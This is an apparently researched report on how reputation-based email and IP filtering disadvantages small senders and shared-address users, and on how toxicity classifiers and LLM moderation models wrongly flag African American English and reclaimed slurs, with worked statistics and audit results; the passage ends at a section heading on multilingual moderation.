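Mail from an address with no record is more likely to run into delivery problems, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshooting* guide, which says a new sender can build a reputation in a couple of weeks or less, depending on volume, the accuracy of the mailing list and complaints. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* recommends sending at a steady rate and raising the volume slowly, commonly by 25% to 100% a day. A shop that starts with 100 messages a day could reach 5,000 in six days at the faster pace, or 18 at the slower one. That is a minor delay for a business that sends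 mail every day, but a charity that writes to its supporters four times a year never builds a steady record, and each of its mailings is a sudden burst after months of almost no mail.

Most small organisations avoid building a sending reputation from nothing by using an email service that sends for many customers from the same addresses. Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that any sender on a shared address affects the reputation of all of them. The senders also share one sending quota, and when they reach it, every domain on that address has to stop sending for a while. Large institutions have the same problem among their own users. In July 2026 Microsoft blocked one of the University of Freiburg's addresses, and the university's *It is sometimes not possible to send emails to Microsoft* (2026) gives spam from two compromised accounts as the probable cause.

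Running a mail server at home is harder still. Many internet providers give home customers dynamic addresses, which pass from one customer to another. Microsoft generally refuses mail from these addresses, whatever the message contains.

### What Gmail, Yahoo and Microsoft require

The three providers' rules rely on three public records that a domain's owner can set up. SPF lists the servers allowed to send mail for the domain. DKIM lets the receiving server check a digital signature on each message. DMARC specifies what the receiving server should do when neither SPF nor DKIM matches the domain in the "From" line.

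| | Gmail | Yahoo | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours | "Significant volume", no figure | More than 5,000 messages a day |
| Authentication | SPF or DKIM for everyone; SPF, DKIM and DMARC for bulk senders | DMARC strongly urged for every domain | SPF, DKIM and DMARC for bulk senders |
| Complaint limit | Under 0.3% for everyone, with under 0.1% advised | Under 0.3% | No figure in its policies |

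The Outlook.com rules come from Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* and have applied since May 2025. Yahoo's complaint limit appears in a vendor's guide, Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*, which applies it to bulk senders. Resend, another vendor, applies it to all senders.

These rules are easier on small senders, who need fewer records, but a small sender can lose that status. A domain that reaches Gmail's threshold once is permanently a bulk sender, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, so one large appeal can change a charity's status. Yahoo also counts forged messages towards its unstated threshold, so a spammer who forges a small club's address could make the club look like a bulk sender.

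Gmail delivery gets gradually worse as complaints about a sender rise, and Google describes a stronger effect from 0.3% upwards. Exceeding the complaint limit does not block a sender outright, but a bulk sender above it loses access to mitigation, Google's term for help with delivery problems, until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Gmail has enforced its other requirements more strictly since November 2025, with penalties that include outright rejection.

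### Complaint limits and small numbers

A small mailing is much more likely than a large one to break a percentage limit by chance, even if their readers are equally happy. Suppose each recipient of a newsletter has a 0.1% chance of reporting it as spam, independently of the others. If the newsletter goes to 500 people, one complaint is a rate of 0.2%, and two are 0.4%, which breaks a 0.3% limit. The chance of no complaints is 0.999^500, or 60.6%, and the chance of exactly one is 500 × 0.001 × 0.999^499, or 30.3%. That leaves a 9% chance of two or more.

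| Recipients | Expected complaints | Complaints that reach 0.3% | Chance per mailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 | 1 | 26% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 2 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 15 | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 300 | practically zero |

If the provider judged each mailing separately, a weekly newsletter to 500 people would have a 99% chance of breaking the limit at least once a year. The newsletter to 100,000 would never break it, although its readers complain at the same rate.

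The problem may be worse for the small newsletter than the calculation suggests. Each provider sees only its own users, so if 200 people on a list of 500 use Gmail, one complaint from them is a rate of 0.5%. Resend advises senders to measure their Yahoo complaint rate against mail that reached the inbox, not all the mail they sent. On that basis, if half of a mailing to 500 Yahoo users goes to spam, one complaint from the other 250 is a rate of 0.4%. Filtering makes the complaint rate more erratic, which could lead to more filtering.

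Averaging over time removes most of the effect of chance. Over ten weekly mailings to 500 people, the chance that the combined rate for all 5,000 messages reaches 0.3% is about 1 in 4,400. Google calculates its spam rate daily, so it in effect judges each mailing of a weekly newsletter separately. The seven-day condition makes this worse for bulk senders. A charity that once sent 5,000 messages in a day and now sends 500 a day would have only about a 52% chance of getting through a given week without a breach.

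Averaging also slows the response to real abuse. Suppose a criminal takes over the newsletter's account and sends a scam to all 500 subscribers, ten of whom complain. That mailing's complaint rate is 2%. But if the previous nine mailings drew complaints at the usual rate, the average over all ten mailings is only 0.29%, and the account is still within the limit.

Requiring a minimum number of complaints has a similar drawback. If a provider acted only after five complaints, it would act against the honest newsletter about once in 6,000 mailings. A spammer who sends 500 messages with a true complaint rate of 1% would exceed the 0.3% limit 96% of the time, but would draw at least five complaints only 56% of the time. Spammers could exploit this by splitting their mail among many small domains.

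A provider could instead fill the gaps in a small sender's record with information about similar senders. For example, it could add 2,000 imaginary messages with a typical complaint rate of 0.1% to every sender's total. Two complaints in 500 messages would then count as four in 2,500, or 0.16%. The addition would make almost no difference to a sender with 100,000 messages. This is a standard way to steady an estimate based on little data, but the result depends on which senders the provider treats as similar. If it uses other senders on the same server and they have bad records, a small sender starts with a bad score, and the effect is larger when the provider knows less about that sender.

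Google does not publish how Gmail scores small senders, so the 9% figure shows what would happen if Gmail applied the limit literally, not how often it penalises anyone. Postmaster Tools, the dashboard where Google reports spam rates, may show no data for a low-volume domain, to protect users' privacy. Google also says that a sender might need to send more mail before its staff can analyse a request for help. A small organisation might therefore have no way to tell whether complaints, another sender at the same address or a technical fault is keeping its mail out of inboxes.

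### Two faults at Outlook.com

From 6 to 9 November 2026, Microsoft accidentally applied part of its bulk-sender rule to senders of all sizes. Outlook.com and Hotmail refused some mail from domains that had no DMARC record, including domains far below the rule's 5,000-message threshold. Microsoft blamed an update to its spam rules, according to an incident notice quoted by Heaton (2026) in *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC*.

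Large senders already needed a DMARC record, so the fault mainly affected smaller senders, which the rule exempts. During the fault, a testing firm, DMARKOFF, sent a message from a domain without a record to 16 mailboxes, and all of them refused it. After the firm added the most basic record, all of them accepted the same message. Some domains with working SPF and DKIM also had mail refused, according to dmarcian's *Outlook.com is rejecting some mail from domains with no DMARC record* (2026). The refusals were permanent, so the sending servers did not try again, and the intended recipients received no notice. Heaton's firm and dmarcian both sell help with these records, but the before-and-after test is good evidence of the cause. Heaton gives no count of refused messages, so the size of the loss is unclear.

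An earlier fault, in February 2026, was less selective. Microsoft's servers began delaying mail from many senders, citing the reputation of their addresses. MXroute's *Delayed email to Microsoft* (2026), a log kept by a small email host, reports that in one 17-hour period Microsoft accepted 46,549 of the host's messages, and MXroute passed another 3,256 (6.5% of the total) to a backup service after repeated delays. MXroute also reports that major corporations had the same trouble, and SparkPost's *Microsoft Mail Delivery Delays and Temporary Rejections* (2026) describes the problem as industry-wide. Faults in reputation systems therefore do not always affect mainly small senders. The November fault did, because the update relied on a record that large senders were much more likely to have.

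Neither fault shows how much mail small senders lose in an ordinary week. The guidance that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft give to senders includes no inbox rates by sender size, by language or by whether the sender runs its own server. Researchers could measure these rates with test accounts, as the North Carolina State group did for campaign mail, by sending the same newsletter in several languages from old and new domains, and from large email services and servers the senders run themselves. Without such results, the case that small senders do worse rests on how the rules work and on isolated incidents.

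### Many households behind one address

Websites also use IP addresses to decide whom to slow down or block, which affects people who never send a newsletter. IPv4, the older and still widespread address format, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had given out their unassigned ones by the early 2010s. Internet providers that ran short turned to carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT).

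A home router gives each phone and laptop a private address, sends all their traffic out under one public address, and keeps track of which reply belongs to which device. With carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), the internet provider repeats this process for many customers at once, so hundreds or even thousands of them can appear to a website as a single address. The customers do not choose this and usually do not know about it.

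In October 2025 Giotsas and Fayed, two researchers at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, published *One IP address, many users*, a study of how websites treat these shared addresses. They first had to find the addresses, since internet providers rarely disclose which ones they share. They traced the route between more than 9,000 volunteers' measurement devices and the devices' own public addresses, looking for the extra step that CGNAT adds. They also searched the names that providers give their addresses for terms such as "cgnat". The two methods gave them more than 200,000 known CGNAT addresses, which they combined with 180,000 addresses of VPNs and proxies (services that route many people's traffic through one point) and almost 900,000 ordinary ones.

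They then trained a classifier to tell the three kinds apart using a 1% sample of web traffic. It relied mainly on how varied the traffic from an address was. A thousand households use many different devices and visit unrelated sites, whereas a single automated scanner may send just as many requests that all look alike. The classifier was right about 98% of the time, and most of its mistakes were VPN or proxy addresses that it labelled as CGNAT.

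Cloudflare's customers rate-limited CGNAT addresses, which many people share, three times as often as other addresses. Rate limiting means refusing further requests from an address that has made too many in a short time. Yet on average, bots made 7% of the requests from CGNAT addresses and 13.1% of those from other addresses.

Unshared addresses had a higher average bot rate because some of them carried almost nothing but bots. The median rates were almost identical, at 4.8% and 4.7%, so a typical shared address was no cleaner than a typical unshared one. A shared address can also send more bot requests despite a lower bot rate if it carries far more traffic. If 7% of a shared address's 100,000 requests come from bots, it sends 7,000 bot requests, while an unshared address that sends 1,000 requests at the 13.1% rate sends only 131. A website that limits the shared address may be reacting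 to a real nuisance, but it also turns away people who have done nothing wrong.

A shared address can often exceed a site's limit without any bot traffic. Suppose a site allows 100 requests a minute from each address, and an ordinary visitor makes five. One household will never reach the limit. But if 30 customers behind the same address visit at once, perhaps because exam results have just come out, they make 150 requests and the site starts refusing some of them. Giotsas and Fayed think this kind of sharing probably explains the higher rate.

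They found that Cloudflare's bot detection was not biased against shared addresses, and that the difference came from limits set by its customers. This is Cloudflare's assessment of its own product, although the similar median bot rates are consistent with it. The threefold figure counts addresses, not people. Since each limited address may serve hundreds of people, the gap in the number of people affected could be much larger.

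CGNAT is most common where addresses are scarcest. Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, before most people elsewhere were online. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia now relies on CGNAT, and African providers also put more customers behind each shared address. Giotsas and Fayed did not report rate limiting country by country, so the conclusion that people in these regions have more requests refused is an inference, though a reasonable one. Applying the same limit to every address is enough to cause this, even if no website treats African visitors differently.

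### Blocklists in 2019 and 2020

Blocklists of addresses that have sent spam or attacks can do more harm than a rate limit because they may shut an address out for days. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) studied how often these lists include addresses that more than one person uses. They followed 151 public lists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020, during which about 2.2 million addresses appeared on them.

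The researchers looked for two kinds of address reuse. To find shared addresses, they contacted users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and checked whether different users answered from one address at once. To find dynamic addresses, they searched records from measurement devices in people's homes for devices whose address changed about once a day.

About 60% of the lists contained at least one address that several people were using at once, and 53% contained at least one dynamic address. These percentages make the problem look larger than it is, because a single such address is enough to count a whole list. The researchers found 29,700 simultaneously shared addresses and 22,700 dynamic ones, each group a little over 1% of all the listed addresses. They detected only two users behind 68.5% of the simultaneously shared addresses, and at most 78 behind any one of them.

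All of these are minimum figures. The first method missed everyone who did not use BitTorrent, so an address with two detected users might have served hundreds of people. The second relied on devices that are mostly in Europe and North America, so it provided little information about the regions where Cloudflare later found the most sharing.

The lists dropped most reused addresses within two days, including 77.5% of the dynamic ones and 60% of the simultaneously shared ones. But the shared ones stayed listed for ten days on average, because a minority remained much longer. The longest listings lasted all 44 days of the second observation period, so some may have continued after it ended.

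People who lose access this way have few options. Ramanathan and colleagues describe someone who repeatedly had to prove they were human on Cloudflare-protected sites because another user of the same address was sending spam. At the time, Cloudflare advised getting a new address by resetting the router or asking the internet provider. A fixed address of their own was too expensive or unavailable for many customers. Where addresses are dynamic, the next customer may get the bad one.

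### The case for reputation filtering, and possible remedies

Defenders of reputation filtering have a strong argument. Looking up an address takes very little work, and a server can refuse a connection before it receives the message or the attack. Suspicion of newcomers is also useful, because if every new domain started with full trust, a spammer could register one each morning and abandon it at night. Requiring senders to earn a reputation over weeks makes this harder, though it also burdens honest newcomers.

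The argument for blocking addresses despite the harm to bystanders is strongest in an emergency. When an attacker floods a website with traffic from thousands of machines, Ramanathan and colleagues recommend blocking every address on the relevant lists and accepting that harm. Otherwise the site might go down for everyone.

In everyday filtering, precision can look excellent because the filter counts addresses instead of people. If one of 100 customers behind an address has a computer that sends spam, listing the address is correct, but 99 of the 100 people affected are innocent. Network operators know about this problem. In a survey by Ramanathan and colleagues, 59% of 65 operators used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about address reuse, 56% thought CGNAT made the lists less accurate and 76% thought dynamic addresses did.

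Websites need to treat shared addresses differently, which they can do only if they know which addresses are shared. Cloudflare plans to use its classifier to adjust its own products and to help customers set better limits. Ramanathan and colleagues published their list of reused addresses for the same purpose. For spam, they suggest greylisting, in which a mail server temporarily refuses a message from a doubtful address and accepts it if the sender tries again. Ordinary mail servers retry automatically, while much spam software does not, so an honest sender's message is delayed by some minutes instead of lost. They also suggest that companies such as Google and Cloudflare warn people who share an address with an infected device, since the device may belong to someone in their household.

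Email providers can give more weight to a sender's domain and less to its server. Google already keeps some sending quotas separately for each domain, so one customer of an email service can reach its limit without stopping the others. Microsoft lets a new server inherit part of the reputation of an established domain. Both measures help a small organisation with a good record avoid being penalised for other senders' behaviour, but neither helps an organisation that has no record yet. Microsoft also works with Validity, a company that certifies senders, though certification does not guarantee delivery. Google and Yahoo describe no comparable option in their general guidance, and Gmail's Verified Sender Program is open only to political committees.

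The lasting remedy for shared internet addresses is IPv6, a newer system with enough addresses for every device. Adoption has been slow, and meanwhile internet providers have put more customers on shared addresses through carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT).

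## Toxicity filters, dialect and reclaimed words

Online platforms use toxicity filters to find hate speech, threats and abuse. The filters score the words in a post. A man who mentions that he is gay uses a word that other people use as an insult, and a filter trained on enough of those insults may flag his post. A filter can fail by removing content that breaks no rule (over-moderation) or by leaving up content that does (under-moderation).

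### How a harmless word comes to count as abuse

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments, pay people (annotators) to label each one as abusive or harmless, and train a program to predict the labels from the text. Each step can lead the classifier to associate a group's name or way of speaking with abuse.

Abuse is rare in most conversations, so developers tend to collect training comments from places where it is common, which skews the sample. For example, 1,000 of the 10,000 comments in a training set might be abusive. If "gay" appears in 100 comments and 60 of those are abusive, a comment with the word is six times as likely to be abusive as the average comment. The other words in "I am gay" provide little evidence either way, so the classifier may score the comment at about 0.6, above a threshold of 0.5. The score reflects the training set even if 95% of the comments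 with that word are harmless on the website where the filter runs.

A few individuals can skew a sample too. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of hateful tweets in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well on such data by recognising one person's style.

Labelling also introduces errors, because African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, can sound rude to annotators who do not know it. Suppose they wrongly label 20% of harmless tweets in the dialect as abusive, but only 5% of other harmless tweets. The classifier will learn to use the dialect's features to predict abuse, because they do predict the label. Developers will not notice the problem when they test the classifier on tweets they held back, because the same annotators labelled those too, and a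 classifier that reproduces their mistakes will score better than one that avoids them.

The third problem is that classifiers rely on single words. HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, includes harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted group has taken over as terms of pride or friendship. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites 2021 results in which four classifiers were right about only 18% to 40% of these sentences, but almost always right about harmless swearing. The likely reason is that training data contain plenty of friendly swearing and very few friendly slurs.

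These errors also affect the same people repeatedly, because people keep using the same words. If real posts resemble the test sentences, someone who uses a reclaimed word in ten posts a month would have six to eight of them flagged. On a platform that suspends accounts after several violations, that person could soon lose their account.

### First findings, 2018 to 2021

In 2018 Dixon and colleagues showed that identity terms can become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in abusive training examples. To measure the effect, they generated 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic, by putting different identity terms into the same templates. If "Being gay is great" scores higher for toxicity than "Being straight is great", the identity term must have caused the difference. Targeted Victory used the same logic when it sent two emails that differed only in their donation link.

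In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were written in African American English or by people who identified themselves as African American. That year, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five annotated Twitter datasets. All five classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English than for standard American English.

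These figures are disparities, so they do not show how many labels were wrong. But in an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators who were told the likely dialect of each tweet labelled significantly fewer tweets as offensive, which suggests that at least some of the original labels came from unfamiliarity with the dialect. In later work, described by Sabadin and colleagues, Sap's group found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

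Other groups had similar trouble. In 2021 Dias Oliva and colleagues ran the tweets of prominent American drag queens through Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Jigsaw, which is owned by Google's parent company. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults to cope with hostility, and the scores did not distinguish these from real insults.

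### Five commercial services in 2024

Many websites rent a filter instead of building one. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five such services, using texts from four labeled English datasets. The table shows results for two of the datasets: Civil Comments, which has longer online comments, and HateXplain, which has short posts with more explicit language.

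| Service | Harmless comments flagged (Civil Comments) | Harmless posts flagged (HateXplain) | Hateful posts missed (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 20% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

The false-positive rate depends heavily on the text. Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless texts in Civil Comments and 42.3% in the other dataset. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published Civil Comments, so Perspective may have had an advantage on that dataset. A website that relied on the lower figure could wrongly flag far more posts than it expected if its users write short, blunt posts.

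Keeping the false-positive rate low can also mean missing more hateful text. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated dataset of hateful statements that mostly avoid slurs, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

Errors also varied by group. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 (92.5%) of the harmless ones. The service flagged 39.1% of harmless text in ToxiGen as a whole, and Google may have set it to be cautious on the assumption that people would review the results. A site that deleted everything the service flagged would have removed nearly every statement about Jewish people in this sample.

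To isolate the effect of single words, Hartmann and colleagues swapped 34 identity terms for their majority counterparts, such as "gay" for "straight", and compared the scores. Terms for LGBT people raised the score on every service and in both datasets tested. For "gay", the average increase was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "white", so the increase does not apply to every minority. But low scores can let hate through, and the services tended to miss more of the hate aimed at Asian and Latino people, perhaps because the training data contained few examples of it. OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall.

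The only evidence on dialect in this audit comes from a sample of mistakes that two of the researchers read and sorted by cause. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of the wrongly flagged texts, depending on the service, reclaimed words for up to 10%, and neutral mentions of a group for 6% to 27%. These are shares of the mistakes, not error rates, so if a dataset contains few posts in African American English, dialect cannot cause many of its mistakes, however badly the service handles those posts. The researchers also thought that 2% to 13% of the supposedly harmless texts were hateful and had been mislabelled.

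Another limit of the group results is that they concern texts *about* a group, which both members and hostile outsiders can write. The audit did not record who wrote each text, so its figures do not measure what share of a Jewish or Black user's own posts a service would flag.

### Comparing a group with the average

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) measured "speech suppression", the false-positive rate for texts related to a group divided by the false-positive rate for all texts. A value of 2 means that a filter wrongly flags texts related to the group twice as often as texts overall. For services that return only scores, they compared median scores for harmless texts instead.

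They tested Perspective, the Google and OpenAI services, Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude, which was given a moderation prompt, on about 544,000 comments and tweets and about 24,000 longer texts, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. They tagged the texts for nine groups, including majority groups such as men and white people. They used age ratings to judge the filters' decisions on plot summaries, reasoning that a filter should not block the summary of a film suitable for 13-year-olds.

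Every service had a value above 1 for at least one group. On comments and tweets, the worst value was 2.19 for OpenAI's flags (for non-Christian religions) and 2.33 for Llama Guard (for white people). Perspective had the lowest worst value, 1.58 (for LGBT people). Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, had worked on this problem since 2018, so developers can probably reduce such gaps by working on them.

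A service can have a lower ratio than another and still wrongly flag more texts. On the longer texts, OpenAI's false-positive rate for men was 5.05 times its overall rate, and Claude's was 2.96 times its overall rate. But OpenAI's overall rate was about 3%, so it wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless texts about men. Claude's overall rate was about 8%, so it wrongly flagged about 25%.

The result for men may arise because the films tagged as being about men are more violent, rather than because of the word "man". Violence was the most common theme when Proebsting and colleagues read a sample of the wrongly flagged longer texts. The template sentences from 2018 can show whether the identity term itself causes errors, because they differ only in that term. On those, OpenAI's service had a value of 0 for men but 3.59 for LGBT people, so the term caused errors for LGBT people but not for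 men. OpenAI had used similar templates in training, which had brought the value to zero or nearly zero for most groups.

Some of the other high values may also overstate the harm. Google's service returns scores for topics such as "Religion & Belief" and "Health" alongside categories such as "Toxic", and the researchers used whichever score was highest. A harmless summary of a film about a mosque could accurately score high on religion and still be counted as suppressed speech. Google's value of 3.58 for non-Christian religions on the longer texts probably includes cases like this. A website would block such texts only if it chose to act on the religion score. However, in a statistical model that accounted for text length and other group tags, texts about non-Christian religions fared worse on all five services, not only Google's.

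### Dialect in newer models

Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models still handle African American English differently, though neither measured moderation errors. One of them, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, examines which wording a model prefers. In its example, five of six models gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room" as a continuation of "But I ain't doing no dishes". A model that favors standard English will not necessarily flag the dialect as abuse, but it predicts how the dialect's speakers write less accurately.

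*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews earlier research that points to a possible cause. Developers use automated quality and toxicity filters on language models' training text, and these filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. If this filtering is a cause, the errors of one generation of filters could carry over to the next, because a model trained on little text in a dialect is more likely to misclassify that dialect when a platform uses the model for moderation.

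A direct test would run current moderation models on posts in both dialects that people familiar with the dialects consider harmless, then compare the false-positive rates. Until researchers publish such results for the newest models, the twofold gap from 2019 is a poor guide to how large those models' errors are, because both the models and the training methods have changed.

### From a trained classifier to a written policy

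Jigsaw is now retiring Perspective. In 2021 the service handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media. It was free and came with more advice on thresholds and known weaknesses than the other services in the 2024 audit. Hartmann and colleagues had warned that small organisations that depend on a large company's filter are vulnerable when the company's priorities change.

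*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes large language models as the emerging replacement for trained classifiers. A classifier's rules are implicit in the thousands of labels it was trained on. Nobody decided that "gay" should count against a comment, and removing the effect means changing the data and retraining. With a language model, a platform can write its policy in ordinary English, put it in the prompt along with a post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. The platform can change the wording in minutes, and if it publishes the policy, outsiders can check the results against it.

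However, the model still applies the policy using associations from its training, and a short policy cannot settle every case. Llama Guard 3 works from a published list of hazards, which defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. A Black man who greets a friend with the n-word does neither, yet Chance and Chang found that Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the word at a high rate. Some moderation models also leave the platform no policy to edit. In Chance and Chang's tests, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, a model from the research institute AllenAI, gave the same kind of fixed verdict whatever definitions the researchers wanted to add.

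### Eight models and 300 posts

Chance and Chang's audit used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here the slur for gay men). The posts came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 members of the affected communities judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed, assuming the post's author belonged to the group. Chance and Chang took the majority view on each post as the correct answer, which classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

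They tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective for comparison. Agreement with the majority view was poor, with overall scores between -0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with extra definitions in the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so this result is better evidence of the danger of using it for social media than of how well it does its intended job.

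The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly all of them agreed with the majority less often than chance would predict. Chance and Chang conclude that such systems place a particular burden on Black users. That may be true, but it is hard to tell from these scores because the annotators disagreed among themselves. On a similar scale, where 0 is chance agreement, their agreement about whether a slur was reclaimed followed the same order as the systems' results, at 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and -0.03 for the n-word. If six people agree about the n-word no more than chance would predict, their majority view is close to random, and even an excellent moderator would appear to fail when measured against it.

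The flagging rates are better evidence because they depend less on which posts use a slur in a reclaimed way. A system that flags nearly every post containing a given slur must be flagging the friendly ones too, however many there are. By that standard, WildGuard failed for all three slurs, and Llama Guard 3 did badly on the n-word and the f-word.

The sample is also small. With 100 posts per slur, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between systems mean little. Chance and colleagues had picked posts that another classifier rated as either highly toxic or not toxic, which leaves out much of the range in between. The general-purpose models date from 2024 or earlier, well behind what platforms could use by late 2026. The audit did not test newer models, which may do better.

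Tests like this also don't show what platforms run in practice. Gabani (2026) notes in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* that there is little public evidence on real deployments, partly because publishing details could help people evade the filters. A platform might combine a model with user reports, account history and human review, so its final error rate could be much higher or lower than the model's.

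### Why definitions changed the reasons more than the decisions

Chance and Chang ran each adjustable system twice, with a different prompt each time. The first prompt only asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The second defined both terms and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. The human annotators had also worked under that assumption, so the first prompt had put the models at a disadvantage.

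The second prompt brought GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma closer to the human majority, but moved Llama 3.1 and WildChat further from it. The models' explanations changed much more consistently. They had mentioned details such as emojis, hashtags and power dynamics under the first prompt, but under the second they used terms from the definitions, such as "pride", "camaraderie" and "low opinion". The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the second prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*.

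A definition describes what a model should look for, but does not settle whether a particular post has it. If a post contains only a slur and a laughing emoji, a model can write that it expresses camaraderie or that it does not, and either answer will sound like an application of the policy. The order of the answer may also matter, because the first prompt asked for the label before the reasoning, so the label was already fixed when the explanation began. Asking for the reasoning first might give the definitions more influence, although Chance and Chang did not test this.

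Google's moderation model, ShieldGemma, shows how an apparent improvement can come from leniency alone. It estimates the probability that a post breaks a written policy and flags the post if the probability exceeds 0.5. The researchers added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones.

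ShieldGemma's F1 score, which measures how well a system finds reclaimed posts without including derogatory ones, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. But most of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that labeled every post reclaimed would score 0.74. The extra sentence made ShieldGemma less strict, which helped on this sample, but barely improved its ability to tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. On a website where most uses of a slur are attacks, the same change could do more harm than good.

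### What the filter cannot see

Defenders of automated moderation can reply that some of these errors are unavoidable, because the same words can be friendly from one person and hateful from another. A filter that processes only the text cannot identify the speaker.

For some posts this is correct. Suppose people post the same five-word sentence containing a slur 100 times, 70 times among friends in the group the slur targets and 30 times as an attack by outsiders. A filter that uses only the sentence has to treat all 100 posts alike, so it will either remove 70 harmless posts or leave up 30 attacks. No such filter can make fewer than 30 errors on these posts, however good the model is, but the platform still chooses which error to make and therefore who is harmed by it.

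Perspective in effect scored posts containing the n-word as if outsiders had written them all. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether a moderation model should report each post, first assuming that the author belonged to the group the word targets and then assuming that the author did not. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the average gap between the two was 0.14 when the author was assumed to be an outsider and 0.42 when the author was assumed to be Black. For the f-word, the gap was almost the same under both assumptions, and for the b-word, Perspective's scores were slightly closer to the annotators' answers about insiders.

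Many other errors have nothing to do with the speaker. For example, Perspective gave a much higher score than the annotators did to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the British slang word for them. Anyone who knows the slang can understand the post without knowing who wrote it. Neutral mentions of a group can also be understood without knowing the speaker, and they made up over a quarter of the wrongly flagged texts that Hartmann and colleagues examined from Microsoft's service. OpenAI largely removed this error for several groups on simple sentences, so a lack of information about the speaker does not excuse it.

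Platforms also have context that they do not pass to the filter, such as the post being replied to, the topic of the forum and whether the sender and recipient regularly talk. Earlier studies that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that information about the sender and the conversation improves moderation. Using a person's race or sexuality would be riskier, because the platform would have to ask for it or guess it, and a harasser could lie. The conversation is safer to use and may often be enough, since friends usually respond to a greeting differently than strangers respond to an attack.

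Even knowing everything about the speaker would not settle every case. When the annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, their agreement on whether to report a post was only 0.17 to 0.20. Some people object to a slur no matter who uses it, while others use it daily, so no single rule will satisfy both.

A platform can still reduce the harm from such errors. Chance and Chang suggest sending posts to human reviewers when the meaning depends on the speaker. On a site with a million posts a day, if 0.2% contain one of these words and each takes 30 seconds to review, that is about 17 hours a day, or two full-time reviewers. A large platform can afford this, though the reviewers would need to know the dialects and communities involved, or they would repeat the annotators' mistakes. A small site could put a warning on a doubtful post instead of deleting it. Raising the threshold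 for everyone to spare a dialect's speakers is less attractive because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, it also leaves those speakers with less protection from abuse.

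## Moderation errors across languages

Developers of toxicity filters have more text and labelled examples in English than in any other language. Many widely spoken languages, including Tamil, which has about 80 million speakers, are "low-resource", meaning they have little digital text and few labelled examples for training classifiers. A platform can apply the same written rules everywhere and still make more mistakes in these languages, much as filters trained on standard English misclassify African American English.

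### One day of tweets in eight languages

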